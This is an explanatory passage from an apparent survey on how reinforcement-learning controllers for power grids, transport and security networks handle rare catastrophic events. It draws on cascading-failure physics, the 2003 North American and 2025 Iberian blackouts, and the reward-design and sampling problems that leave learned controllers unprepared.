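# Robustness of Reinforcement Learning to Rare Catastrophic Events in Power Grids, Transport Networks and Security Systems

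## Reinforcement learning, infrastructure networks and rare events

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller takes an action, usually inside a simulator, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Researchers have used RL for board games and robots, and for infrastructure such as power grids, road and rail networks, and security patrols.

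Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, point out that in transport networks, security systems and power grids, the failure of a small set of nodes, or an attack on them, can destabilise the whole system. This makes infrastructure difficult for reinforcement learning, because such failures are rare and a controller that learns from experience gets very little experience of them.

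### How a controller learns

Take a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that links power stations to towns. One line is carrying 108% of the power that it can carry without overheating. The controller has three options:

- Do nothing, in case demand falls by itself.
- Take a topology action: switch a line or, as here, regroup the connections at a nearby substation so that some of the power follows another path.
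- Redispatch: have one power station produce less and another produce more.

The state is everything the controller observes before choosing an action: which lines are in service, how much power flows on each, what the generators produce and what customers draw. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The designer chooses the reward, which might be 1 for every five-minute step in which the grid stays in operation, minus a penalty for any redispatch. An episode is one simulated run. A week-long episode has 2,016 steps, or fewer if the grid collapses.

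Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE that models the grid in five-minute steps. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and its power moves onto the remaining lines (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). The episode ends if a generator or a group of customers loses its connection to the grid.

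Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100. At this setting, a penalty for a blackout one day (288 five-minute steps) ahead has only about 5.5% of the weight of the same penalty now.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the estimated total discounted future reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. In the example, the estimates might be 30 for doing nothing, 90 for the topology action and 85 for redispatch. Doing nothing has a low estimate because the line may disconnect and overload its neighbours, after which the controller earns no more reward. A controller that picks the action with the highest estimate regroups the substation.

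The numbers start out as guesses. Q-learning, one of the basic RL algorithms, corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the current state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the state that follows. The maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′, so it is the best the controller expects to do from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in square brackets is the error, the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence.

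Suppose the controller regroups the substation, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best Q-value is 96. The old estimate was 90, and the new evidence is 1 + 0.99 × 96 = 96.04. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to about 90.6.

This rule corrects one estimate with another, so a blackout at first lowers only the value of the action immediately before it. Further updates are needed to carry the loss back to the decision that caused the blackout. The proof that Q-learning reaches the right values also requires training to keep returning to every action in every state, but a state that arises only after two lines fail on a winter evening may come up once in training, or never.

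The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Real grids have far too many states for that, so the controllers built for them typically use a neural network instead, which estimates values for unfamiliar states from their resemblance to familiar ones. Those estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate for a grid in the middle of a breakdown.

### What the controller decides

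A transmission grid controller can use redispatch or topology actions. Redispatch requires paying producers to change their plans. Topology actions cost almost nothing because they use existing equipment, but they are hard to choose because an operator cannot send power from a particular generator to a particular customer. Power divides among the available paths according to physics, so regrouping connections to relieve one line may add load to another. Grid2Op also makes the controller wait before changing the same line or substation again, so a poor choice stays in place for a while.

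In a road network, the controller sets traffic signals, deciding which approach gets the green light and for how long. The state might be the queue on each approach, and the reward might be the delay avoided. Rail controllers decide the order in which trains pass a junction or enter a stretch of single track. Holding a late train may keep four others on time, or it may strand a crew due to drive another service an hour later. In both road and rail networks, much of the disruption a decision causes occurs later and elsewhere in the network.

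In security systems, the controller also faces an opponent. The controller decides where to send patrols or which cargo to inspect, and the reward reflects attacks stopped and losses suffered. Klima and colleagues mention earlier uses of RL for patrolling and for protecting rhinos from poachers. Unlike a storm, a poacher may study the patrol schedule, so a policy with a good record can perform worse once its pattern is known.

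### Contingencies and significant rare events

Grid engineers planned for failures long before anyone tried RL. They call the unplanned loss of a component, such as a line or a generator, a contingency. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which sets the operating rules for Europe's transmission grids, sorts contingencies into three classes. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or a single point where power enters or leaves the grid. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is several simultaneous losses with no common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the system's reserves were sized for.

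N-1 security is the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single component. The regulation requires the components still in service after a contingency to keep operating within their limits. The rule mostly covers only single losses because checking combinations adds so many cases. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 possible pairs.

The N-1 rule covers every loss on the operator's list, however unlikely, whereas RL maximises an average in which an unlikely loss has little weight. A controller can achieve an excellent average while leaving the grid one failure away from serious trouble for a few hours each week. The European Commission calls this the alert state: all flows are within limits, but a listed contingency would be too much for the available remedies. The basic Grid2Op task does not penalise this state. Van der Sar and colleagues describe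 the standard rules as an N-0 setting, which anticipates no contingencies. Later competitions added an opponent that attacks lines.

"Significant rare event" is a broader term, which Klima and colleagues use for both component failures and attacks. It means an event too improbable to appear often in training but damaging enough to determine whether a controller is acceptable. Contingencies and significant rare events overlap only in part. Losing one line on a mild night is a contingency and probably does no harm. Losing the same line during a heatwave, with its neighbour out for maintenance, could be a significant rare event. A hijacked control signal could also be one, even with every component intact. Klima and colleagues' remedy, the κ-operator, changes the learning update to include the value the next state would have if someone or something else took control.

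### Tight coupling

Whether a local failure stays local depends partly on how much time and slack the system has. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this point central to *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His later summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the features of a tightly coupled system: processing cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and the only buffers are those designed into the system. A university, by contrast, is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or put off a decision for a week.

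Perrow's chart of technologies puts power grids, rail and airways on the tightly coupled side. *Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018) explains that grids are tightly coupled because electricity is rarely cost-effective to store, so production and consumption have to match at every moment. Batteries have begun to loosen that constraint, and recent versions of Grid2Op include them.

Coupling is separate from complexity, which in Perrow's sense means that parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. A dam, for example, is simple but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. This account of coupling is useful whether or not Perrow's more famous claim is right, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems both complex and tightly coupled. That claim remains in dispute. Brown contrasts it with research on organisations that run hazardous technology with few accidents,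 and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* proposes a different, systems-based approach to safety.

Loosening the coupling between parts of a system may be an alternative to more sophisticated control. According to Perrow, air traffic became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. A spare line or a longer gap between trains gives any controller, learned or human, more time to respond, but it costs money.

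### Robustness and resilience

Robustness means maintaining performance during a disturbance, and resilience means recovering afterwards. EU law covers both with the term "operational security", which the European Commission defines as the capability to retain a normal state or to return to one as soon as possible.

A grid can do better on one of the two and worse on the other. Suppose the same storm hits two grids with equal demand. The first fails to supply 5% of demand for 24 hours, and the second fails to supply 20% for one hour. The first was more robust at the moment of impact, but its customers went without six times as much electricity, equal to 1.2 hours of the whole grid's demand compared with 0.2 hours for the second.

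Most research on learned grid controllers concerns robustness, partly because the simulator ends each episode if the grid collapses. The episode then includes no restoration, so a controller cannot learn to restore the grid or be scored on how well it does so.

### Why people want learned controllers here

The first argument for RL is the large number of possible actions. By default, a substation in Grid2Op has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect. Sixteen connections can be divided between the two busbars in 2^15, or 32,768, distinct ways, including useless ones. One competition grid with only 36 substations offered about 65,000 actions at each step, which gives more than four billion possible sequences over two steps.

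Conventional optimisation methods are poorly suited to a choice this large. Van der Sar and colleagues find that existing methods for regrouping substations are often slow, limited to a few substations, based on simplified physics, or designed to treat the grid as a single snapshot even though each decision affects the next. Human operators also lack the time to simulate every option and often rely on experience. A neural network does its heavy computation during training, so it can then propose an action almost immediately.

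Wind and solar power make the need more pressing because their output changes with the weather, so flows on the grid are harder to predict. The survey cites projections that Dutch electricity consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of sources that operators can turn up and down will fall by roughly 40%. Wind and solar power also make learning harder, because past records become less useful for predicting future flows.

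None of this shows that RL is the best tool. In the 2022 round of the competition that RTE started, the second- and third-placed entries used no learning. Many learned controllers also depend on a shortened list of actions, sometimes a few hundred out of tens of thousands. Shortening the list makes training manageable, but at least one team kept the full list because it feared discarding useful actions. An action that rarely helps in an ordinary week could be needed in a rare emergency.

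Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the omission. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any week, a trial of 100 independent simulated weeks has about a 90% chance of not including it, and a fragile controller could pass with a perfect score. The two questions are therefore whether a controller can be prepared for events that hardly appear in its training, and how anyone could tell that it had been.

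## How a local failure or attack spreads through a network

Most large disasters in power grids are cascading failures, in which one part fails, its load moves to other parts, and some of those fail in turn. The first failure may come from a fault, a storm or an attack. The physics afterwards is the same, although an attacker can pick the line whose loss will do the most damage.

### From one lost line to a blackout

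A typical cascade in a transmission grid goes through five steps:

1. A line trips, which means that switches at its ends disconnect it from the grid.
2. The power it carried moves at once to whatever paths remain.
3. Some lines on those paths now carry more than their limit. Relays, the devices that protect equipment from damage, disconnect them, or they heat up and sag until they touch something.
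4. Each further trip moves more power, until the remaining lines can carry the flow or the grid splits into separate islands.
5. An island rarely has exactly as much generation as demand. If its frequency or voltage strays too far from normal, its generators disconnect to protect themselves and the island blacks out.

The second step has a simple approximate formula, which Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use in a grid controller:

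new flow on a line = old flow + factor × flow on the lost line

The factor is the share of the lost flow that the surviving line picks up. It can be negative, meaning the outage reduces the flow on that line. The factor depends on the grid's layout and electrical properties, so engineers can calculate it before anything fails.

Suppose three identical parallel lines carry 300 MW to a city, 100 MW each. If one trips, each remaining line takes on half of its flow and carries 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 MW. If the limit is 140 MW per line, both remaining lines trip and the city loses its whole supply. If the limit is 160 MW, both stay in service, but losing a second line would put 150 + 150 = 300 MW on the last one, which would trip too.

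Before the first failure, the lines carried 71% of their limit in the grid with the lower limit and 63% in the grid with the higher limit. Both grids were running below their limits, but only the grid with the higher limit meets the N-1 rule.

The factor of 0.5 is obvious here because the lines are identical, but in a meshed grid it takes a calculation. The calculation keeps the lost line in place, adds t MW at its sending end and removes t MW at its receiving end. If the line's total flow is then exactly t, it carries the added power and nothing else, so the rest of the grid behaves as if the line were gone. In the example, each line takes a third of any added power, so 100 + t/3 = t. This gives t = 150, and each of the other lines gains 150/3 = 50 MW. In general, if the lost line takes a share a of a transfer between its own ends and another line takes a share b, the factor for that other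 line is b/(1 − a).

If a equals 1, the formula divides by zero. This happens when the line is the only path between its two ends, so losing it splits the network. The formula also ignores voltage changes, energy losses and reactive power, which mattered in Spain and is explained below. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use the formula to shortlist actions, then check each one in a fuller simulation.

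Once the grid has split, the fate of each island depends on how fast its frequency changes. The heavy spinning rotors of conventional power stations store energy, which slows the change down. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, calculate the rate for Europe's 50 Hz grid as:

rate of change of frequency = 50 Hz × power imbalance / (2 × stored rotational energy)

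If an island is 5 GW short of power, its frequency falls at 1.25 Hz per second with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, and at 0.5 Hz per second with 250 gigawatt-seconds. Load shedding needs time to work, so Titz and colleagues assume that an island blacks out completely if the rate exceeds 1 Hz per second. Under that assumption, the island with less stored energy blacks out and the other survives, although both have the same power shortfall.

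*Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems* (Sami and Naeini, 2023) divides cascades into a slow early phase, a fast phase of escalation, and a final phase in which failures tail off because so much has already failed. Redispatch, load shedding or deliberately splitting the grid can work well in the early phase, but few options remain once escalation starts. A later section covers RL controllers trained for such emergencies.

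### The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada

On 14 August 2003 a cascade that started in Ohio blacked out an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the cascade had a slow phase of about an hour and a fast phase of a few minutes.

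The slow phase went unnoticed because the control-room alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The alarms stopped working shortly after 14:14. The server that ran them failed at 14:41, and the system automatically moved the stalled alarm program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not check with the operators. Without alarms, the operators assumed nothing was wrong and discounted phone calls from neighbouring organisations that had seen signs of trouble.

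From 15:05, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines tripped after touching untrimmed trees, although all three were within their normal ratings. Their power moved to the remaining lines, including a lower-voltage network that began to collapse at 15:39.

At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis–Star, tripped even though there was no short circuit. Its current was so high and its voltage so low that its relay, working as designed, registered a distant fault. Over the next five minutes another 13 important lines tripped on relays of the same kind or with similar settings. The Task Force concluded that after Sammis–Star tripped, neither the operators nor any automatic system then available could have contained the cascade.

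Slower relays might have limited the blackout. One line in the area carried 160–180% of its normal load for 20 minutes before it tripped. If the other lines had held up as well, the grid might have stayed stable for between 15 minutes and an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to recognise the problem and shed load in Ohio. The relays protected individual lines from damage, but by disconnecting the lines they spread the blackout across Michigan and beyond. A learned controller has to work alongside thousands of such devices, which act faster than it does and independently of it.

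Each line failure also changed power flows far away. When Sammis–Star tripped, an extra 100 MW began to flow from the mid-Atlantic states through New York into Ontario. Three minutes later another Ohio line failed, and the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW.

The cascade stopped spreading once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation to meet the demand that remained after fast automatic load shedding.

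### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost all of their mainland electricity supply, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively. Rising voltage, rather than overloaded lines, drove the collapse. The official inquiry, summarised in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that the rising voltage had made generators disconnect one after another, the first time this had been part of a blackout in continental Europe's grid.

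Reactive power flows back and forth between pieces of equipment in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy to anyone. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so high voltage is most common when the transmission grid has little to carry, for example on a sunny day when local solar panels meet much of the demand (UKERC, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

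Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to oscillate. Operators cut exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Then, from 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less and the voltage rose further. The sequence after that took less than half a minute:

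| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW more begins to disconnect, across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

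Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants still running. Those plants had little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage and others had protection set to trip below the required level.

Load shedding started as designed in Spain and Portugal but did not stop the collapse. It corrects falling frequency caused by a shortage of generation, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes its failure to the overvoltage behind this cascade. According to the panel's simulations, more stored rotational energy would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe either. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and Spain had some that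 was not in use. Only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time to do so.

The line-outage formula leaves out voltage, so it would not have predicted any of this. Designers also usually reward grid controllers for keeping lines well below their limits, which is sensible on most days. But in Spain that afternoon, lightly loaded lines were part of the problem, and a controller that accounted only for overloads could have made matters worse.

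### Why averages say little about blackouts

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and colleagues (2004) examined 15 years of North American records in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* and found that the frequency of large blackouts falls off roughly as a power law. Under a power law, making a blackout ten times larger makes it rarer by a fixed factor, whatever its original size. If blackout sizes instead followed a bell curve with an average of 300 MW and a standard deviation of 100 MW, only about one blackout in 780 billion would reach 1,000 MW, whereas real grids produce far larger ones.

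Each failure in a cascade raises the load on the parts still working, so the failures are far from independent. A bell curve, which comes from adding up many independent events, is therefore a poor model of cascade size. If each failure triggers 0.5 further failures on average, the average cascade has two failures in total. At 0.9 it has ten, and at 0.99 it has a hundred. A modest rise in load can make very large cascades much more likely while ordinary days look the same.

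Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, suggest that grids tend to drift towards this sensitive region. Growing demand uses up spare capacity, a blackout prompts investment, and then demand grows again. This drift is harder to establish than the heavy tail. The exact shape of the tail is also uncertain, because 15 years of records contain few of the very largest blackouts.

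The average therefore depends heavily on the few largest blackouts. An invented record in which a tenfold increase in size makes blackouts ten times rarer might contain three groups: 1,000 blackouts of 100 MW, 100 of 1,000 MW and 10 of 10,000 MW. Each group accounts for the same total loss. The average is about 270 MW, although no blackout in the record is that size, and leaving out the ten largest cuts the average by about a third. EEPower's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe’s Power Grid* reports a similar concentration of losses in Europe, where a study of more than 15,000 disruptions attributed 91% of the lost power and 89% of the recovery time to cascading blackouts.

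### Cascades in a future European grid

In a study published in *Joule* in December 2026, Titz and colleagues examined how cascade risk would change as Europe's power system cut its carbon emissions. They simulated a simplified 600-node grid with emissions at 58% of the 1990 level, close to today's, and at lower levels down to zero. Each simulated grid met the N-1 rule at every time step. For each emissions level, they tested the removal of pairs of circuits in about 1.1 billion combinations. After each removal, they recalculated the flows and removed every overloaded line, repeating this until the overloads stopped or the grid split.

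Blackouts were about ten times as common with zero emissions and no countermeasures as in the reference case, and blackouts that cut off more than 80% of demand were about a hundred times as common. Wind and solar power often have to travel further to reach customers, which loads the lines more heavily. Replacing conventional power stations also removes the rotational energy stored in their rotors, and the lowest level of this energy during the year fell from 367 to 180 gigawatt-seconds.

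Medium-sized blackouts, which cut off between 20% and 80% of demand, were unusual at every emissions level. When an imbalance was large enough to bring down most of the grid, it generally brought down the rest as well. The risk of a total blackout is therefore hard to estimate from the number of medium-sized ones, since few occur in this model.

Titz and colleagues tested two remedies. Adding rotational energy, or equipment that imitates it, brought the risk of the largest blackouts back to the reference level for about €1.1 billion a year. Reinforcing selected lines did the same for less than €2.5 billion a year, provided the new capacity stayed in reserve. Adding a fourth line to the three-line example shows why the reserve matters. If the lines still carry 300 MW in total, losing one leaves only 100 MW on each of the other three. But if the owners use the new line to send 450 MW, losing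 one again puts 150 MW on each, and lines with a 140 MW limit fail as before.

The simulation behind the tenfold and hundredfold figures reproduced known weak points, such as Italy's Alpine connections, where the grid split in 2003. But it kept today's transmission lines while changing everything else, so Gandhi and Wolter (2026) treat it as a stress test, not a forecast, in *Wie das Stromnetz in Zukunft verlässlich bleibt*, a set of expert comments on the study. Gandhi, who works on energy systems at the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, also points out that it leaves out voltage problems, oscillations and protection equipment, all of which were decisive in Spain. The results are for cases where two circuits have already failed, and do not include an estimate of how often that happens. They also give every pair of circuits equal weight, so they do not represent a storm that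 hits neighbouring lines or an attacker who looks for the worst pair.

### Queues, late crews and distracted patrols

Transport and security networks carry things other than power, and these things usually move more slowly.

On roads, congestion spreads backwards. A single lane 200 metres long between two sets of traffic lights holds about 28 cars. If 14 cars a minute enter and only 10 leave, an empty lane fills in seven minutes. Cars at the upstream junction then have no room to move forward, even on a green light. If some drivers enter the junction anyway, they also block the cross street, whose traffic may not have been heading for the original bottleneck. When the queues form a loop around a block, each one can hold up the next until nothing moves. Signals further upstream can prevent this by holding cars back early, much as load shedding cuts power to some customers to keep the rest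 supplied, but this delays drivers who cannot see the problem.

Rail and airline delays spread through whatever the services share. If an aircraft lands 50 minutes late, is scheduled to spend 45 minutes at the gate and needs only 35, its next flight leaves 40 minutes late. With the same ten minutes of slack at every stop, the delay disappears after five stops. But if the crew is also due to move to a second aircraft, and a third is waiting for connecting passengers, the late arrival delays three departures, and each of those can pass the delay on through its own crew and passengers. Fleurquin, Ramasco and Eguíluz (2013), in *Systemic Delay Propagation in the US Airport Network*, modelled this process and identified crew and passenger connections as the most important internal factor in the spread of delays.

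Delays also spread between trains because they cannot overtake on the same track. A late train holds up those behind it and any waiting to enter a single-track section from the other end. A delay of a few minutes can turn into a cancellation if the crew reaches its legal limit on working hours before the train leaves.

In a patrol network, an alarm at one site can reduce protection at the others. Suppose two teams rotate among four sites, so that each site has a team present half the time. If an alarm ties up one team, the other must cover the remaining three sites and can be at each only a third of the time. If the rules send both teams to every alarm, those three sites are left unguarded. The weakness spreads through the response rather than through any physical law, so an intruder who knows the rules can set off an alarm to draw teams away from other sites.

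### Networks that depend on each other

Failures can also spread from one infrastructure network to another. For example, a power grid needs a communications network to control it, and the communications network needs power. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models this abstractly with two networks in which each node depends on one node in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it remains attached to the largest connected piece of its own network.

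Removing some power nodes disables the communication nodes that depend on them. This breaks up the communication network, and the nodes cut off from its largest piece also fail. The power nodes that depend on those then fail, and the damage passes back and forth between the networks until it stops or nothing is left. In a single random network with four links per node on average, a large connected piece survives until about 75% of the nodes have been removed. When two such networks are coupled, removing about 39% of the nodes in one destroys both, and they collapse suddenly rather than declining gradually as a single network does.

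The 2025 Iberian blackout disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications. The grid also depended on telecommunications to recover. Power Magazine reports that voice communications failed at power stations and local distribution companies, which slowed the restoration of supply.

The model's weakness is how it represents the spread of failure. It treats a node as safe as long as the node has a working partner and a connection. In a power grid, a line that is still connected can trip because it is overloaded, and the failure that overloaded it may be hundreds of kilometres away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?*, compared measures based only on the pattern of connections with a model of power flow, and found that the connection-based measures can mislead.

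Korkali and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite of Buldyrev's result. They modelled the flow of power and let the grid use its communication network to control a cascade in progress. Tighter coupling between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable in all but their most extreme case. The benefit depends on limiting how failures can cross from one network to the other, for example with backup power for communications. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended that grid operators and key power stations have at least 24 hours of communications that work without the public telephone network.

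## Why ordinary training neglects rare disasters

Ordinary RL training can leave a controller unprepared for a major blackout for three reasons. The blackout may never have occurred in training, accepting the risk may yield a higher average reward, or the reward function may set the penalty for a blackout far below the public's losses. These problems need different remedies, and longer training helps only with the first.

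### Events that never come up

Suppose a disaster occurs in one episode out of 10,000. The chance that it never occurs in 10,000 training episodes is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 episodes. In general, the number of samples needed to see an event even once grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the event's probability (*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, 2026).

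A controller also learns very little from one encounter with a rare emergency, because it can try only one action at a time. If the emergency occurs about once in 10,000 episodes, a controller with 200 possible actions would need about 2 million episodes to try each action once. If each episode is a week, that is roughly 38,000 years of simulated operation.

The shortage gets worse as the controller improves, because a safer controller has fewer failures to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem for self-driving cars, but it applies equally to a grid.

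### Disasters that are worth risking on average

Suppose an action gains 1 per episode but adds a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 0.5, so the action yields a net gain of 0.5 on average. A controller that maximizes expected reward is therefore correct to take it, even if its estimate of the odds is exact.

If the loss were 50,000, the expected loss would be 5 and the action would be a mistake. A controller that never encountered the disaster in training would still choose it, because the action always gained 1. Training it on more disasters would correct this. But with a loss of 5,000, more disasters would only confirm that the action is worthwhile on average. Operators who find that risk unacceptable need a different objective, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which a later section covers.

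Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about rare successes: two policies with the same average reward can have very different chances of an exceptionally good result. Their training method gives more weight to those results. A grid operator is concerned with rare losses instead, but the average is just as uninformative about them.

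### Penalties that are too small

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a common grid reward in which each normal step earns a constant minus the operating cost, and a blackout earns 0. The constant is large enough to keep the reward positive in normal operation. The only penalty for a blackout is therefore the loss of reward for the rest of the episode.

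Suppose each normal five-minute step earns a reward of 1 and a blackout ends the episode. The agent loses about 2,016 if the blackout happens at the start of a week-long episode and 12 if it happens an hour before the end, whatever the size of the blackout. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss never exceeds the reward from 100 normal steps, or just over eight hours of operation.

Some designs add an explicit penalty, and Van der Sar and colleagues list values from 0 to −300. In the designs that use −300, a step with the busiest line at 80% of its limit earns a reward of 1.2, so the penalty cancels the reward from about 21 hours of such steps. The controller also misses a bonus of 500 for completing the episode, which raises the loss to about 56 hours of reward, plus the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

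The reward can even favor a blackout. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of standard grid tasks whose basic reward combines survival, line loading and operating cost, with no separate term for a blackout. Overloads and operating costs can make the total reward for a step negative, and a blackout can then improve the agent's score by ending the episode before more negative rewards accumulate.

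Real blackouts cost far more. *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022) cites an estimate that Italy's 18-hour blackout in 2003 cost €1.2 billion. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) cites a US government estimate of $4–10 billion in US losses from the 2003 North American blackout, but notes that the value of lost supply is hard to estimate and differs between homes, shops and factories.

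To rank entries, the 2022 grid competition priced a blackout at the market value of the electricity left to supply in the scenario, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, a full week without the 61,800 MW lost in the North American blackout would come to about $520 million, roughly an eighth of the lower estimate of that blackout's cost. In an earlier round, contestants could choose their own training reward, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021).

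A bigger penalty may not help by itself. Van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers with six reward functions on a 14-substation grid. When neither training nor testing included line attacks, average survival rates all fell between 84% and 89%. The baseline controller left 21% of episodes unfinished in that setting, so every version had many failures to learn from. Controllers trained under line attacks varied more in the same tests, from 45% to 74%. When the event is rare, a bigger penalty also makes learning noisier.

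### Noisy updates and forgetting

Many grid controllers learn by policy gradient. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates which small change to the neural network would most increase the average reward (the gradient) and makes that change.

An action that gains 1 but has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000 loses 4 per episode on average. If the controller takes it in every episode of a 1,000-episode batch, there is a 90% chance that no disaster occurs and the action appears to gain 1 per episode. There is a 9% chance of exactly one disaster, which makes the action appear to lose 49 per episode. No batch average is close to −4. Most updates push the controller towards the action, and an occasional one pushes it sharply away.

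Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, if a rare event has probability p, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least 1/p times what it would be if the calculation kept only the rare events. For a one-in-10,000 event, that is a factor of at least 10,000. They assume that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but a grid controller has plenty to learn on ordinary days, so the exact factor does not apply to it. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) warns that such high variance can produce bad policies, and uses fixed rules instead of learning for part of the safety task.

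Another option is to train without gradients. An evolution strategy tries out variations of a whole policy and favours the better ones. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) found that rarity did not affect such a strategy in a task about choosing a partner. But the rare event in that task was an opportunity for reward. No method that compares results can penalise a policy for a disaster that never occurs in its trials.

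Neural networks also forget, because they use the same parameters to make estimates for ordinary and rare states, and thousands of ordinary updates can overwrite what they learned from one emergency. Experience replay reduces this forgetting by storing past steps and training on them again. However, a store of the latest million steps covers only about 500 week-long episodes, so an event that occurs in one in 10,000 episodes would be absent from it about 95% of the time.

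Several grid controllers use prioritised replay, which reuses a step more often if its Q-value estimate was badly wrong. Another controller prioritises episodes in which the grid fails early if the controller does nothing. Both methods make better use of the emergencies in the training data, but they cannot add missing ones.

### Oversampling with a correction

In a simulator, the designer can make disasters more common, but without a correction the controller learns to operate a grid where disasters are frequent. Van der Sar and colleagues compared a controller trained under frequent line attacks with one trained without them. In tests without attacks, the attack-trained controller had a survival rate of 57.9%, against 87.3% for the other. In tests with attacks, its survival rate was 5.7%, against 4.7% for the other. Its training curve suggests that it never learned well, so the mismatch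 between training and test conditions may explain only part of its lower survival rate in the tests without attacks.

Importance sampling corrects the mix by giving each episode a weight:

weight = true probability / training probability

Suppose the designer raises the disaster's probability from one in 10,000 to one in ten:

| | Ordinary episode | Disaster episode |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
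| Training probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 1.111 | 0.001 |
| Expected number in 10,000 episodes | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected number after weighting | 9,999 | 1 |

The controller encounters 1,000 disasters, but each has a weight of 1/1,000, so together they count as one. A loss of 50,000 therefore counts as 50, and since it occurs in a tenth of episodes, the average loss is 5, which is correct. Without oversampling, estimating that average with the same precision would take about 1,100 times as many episodes.

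### Choosing what to oversample

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) built this correction into the learning update. Their algorithm assumes that the designer knows which event matters and its true probability, and that the controller's actions do not affect that probability. It starts by simulating the event half the time, then adjusts the rate in each state to match the event's share of that state's estimated value, counting gains and losses by their absolute size. If the disaster accounts for 15% of the total, the algorithm simulates it about 15% of the time.

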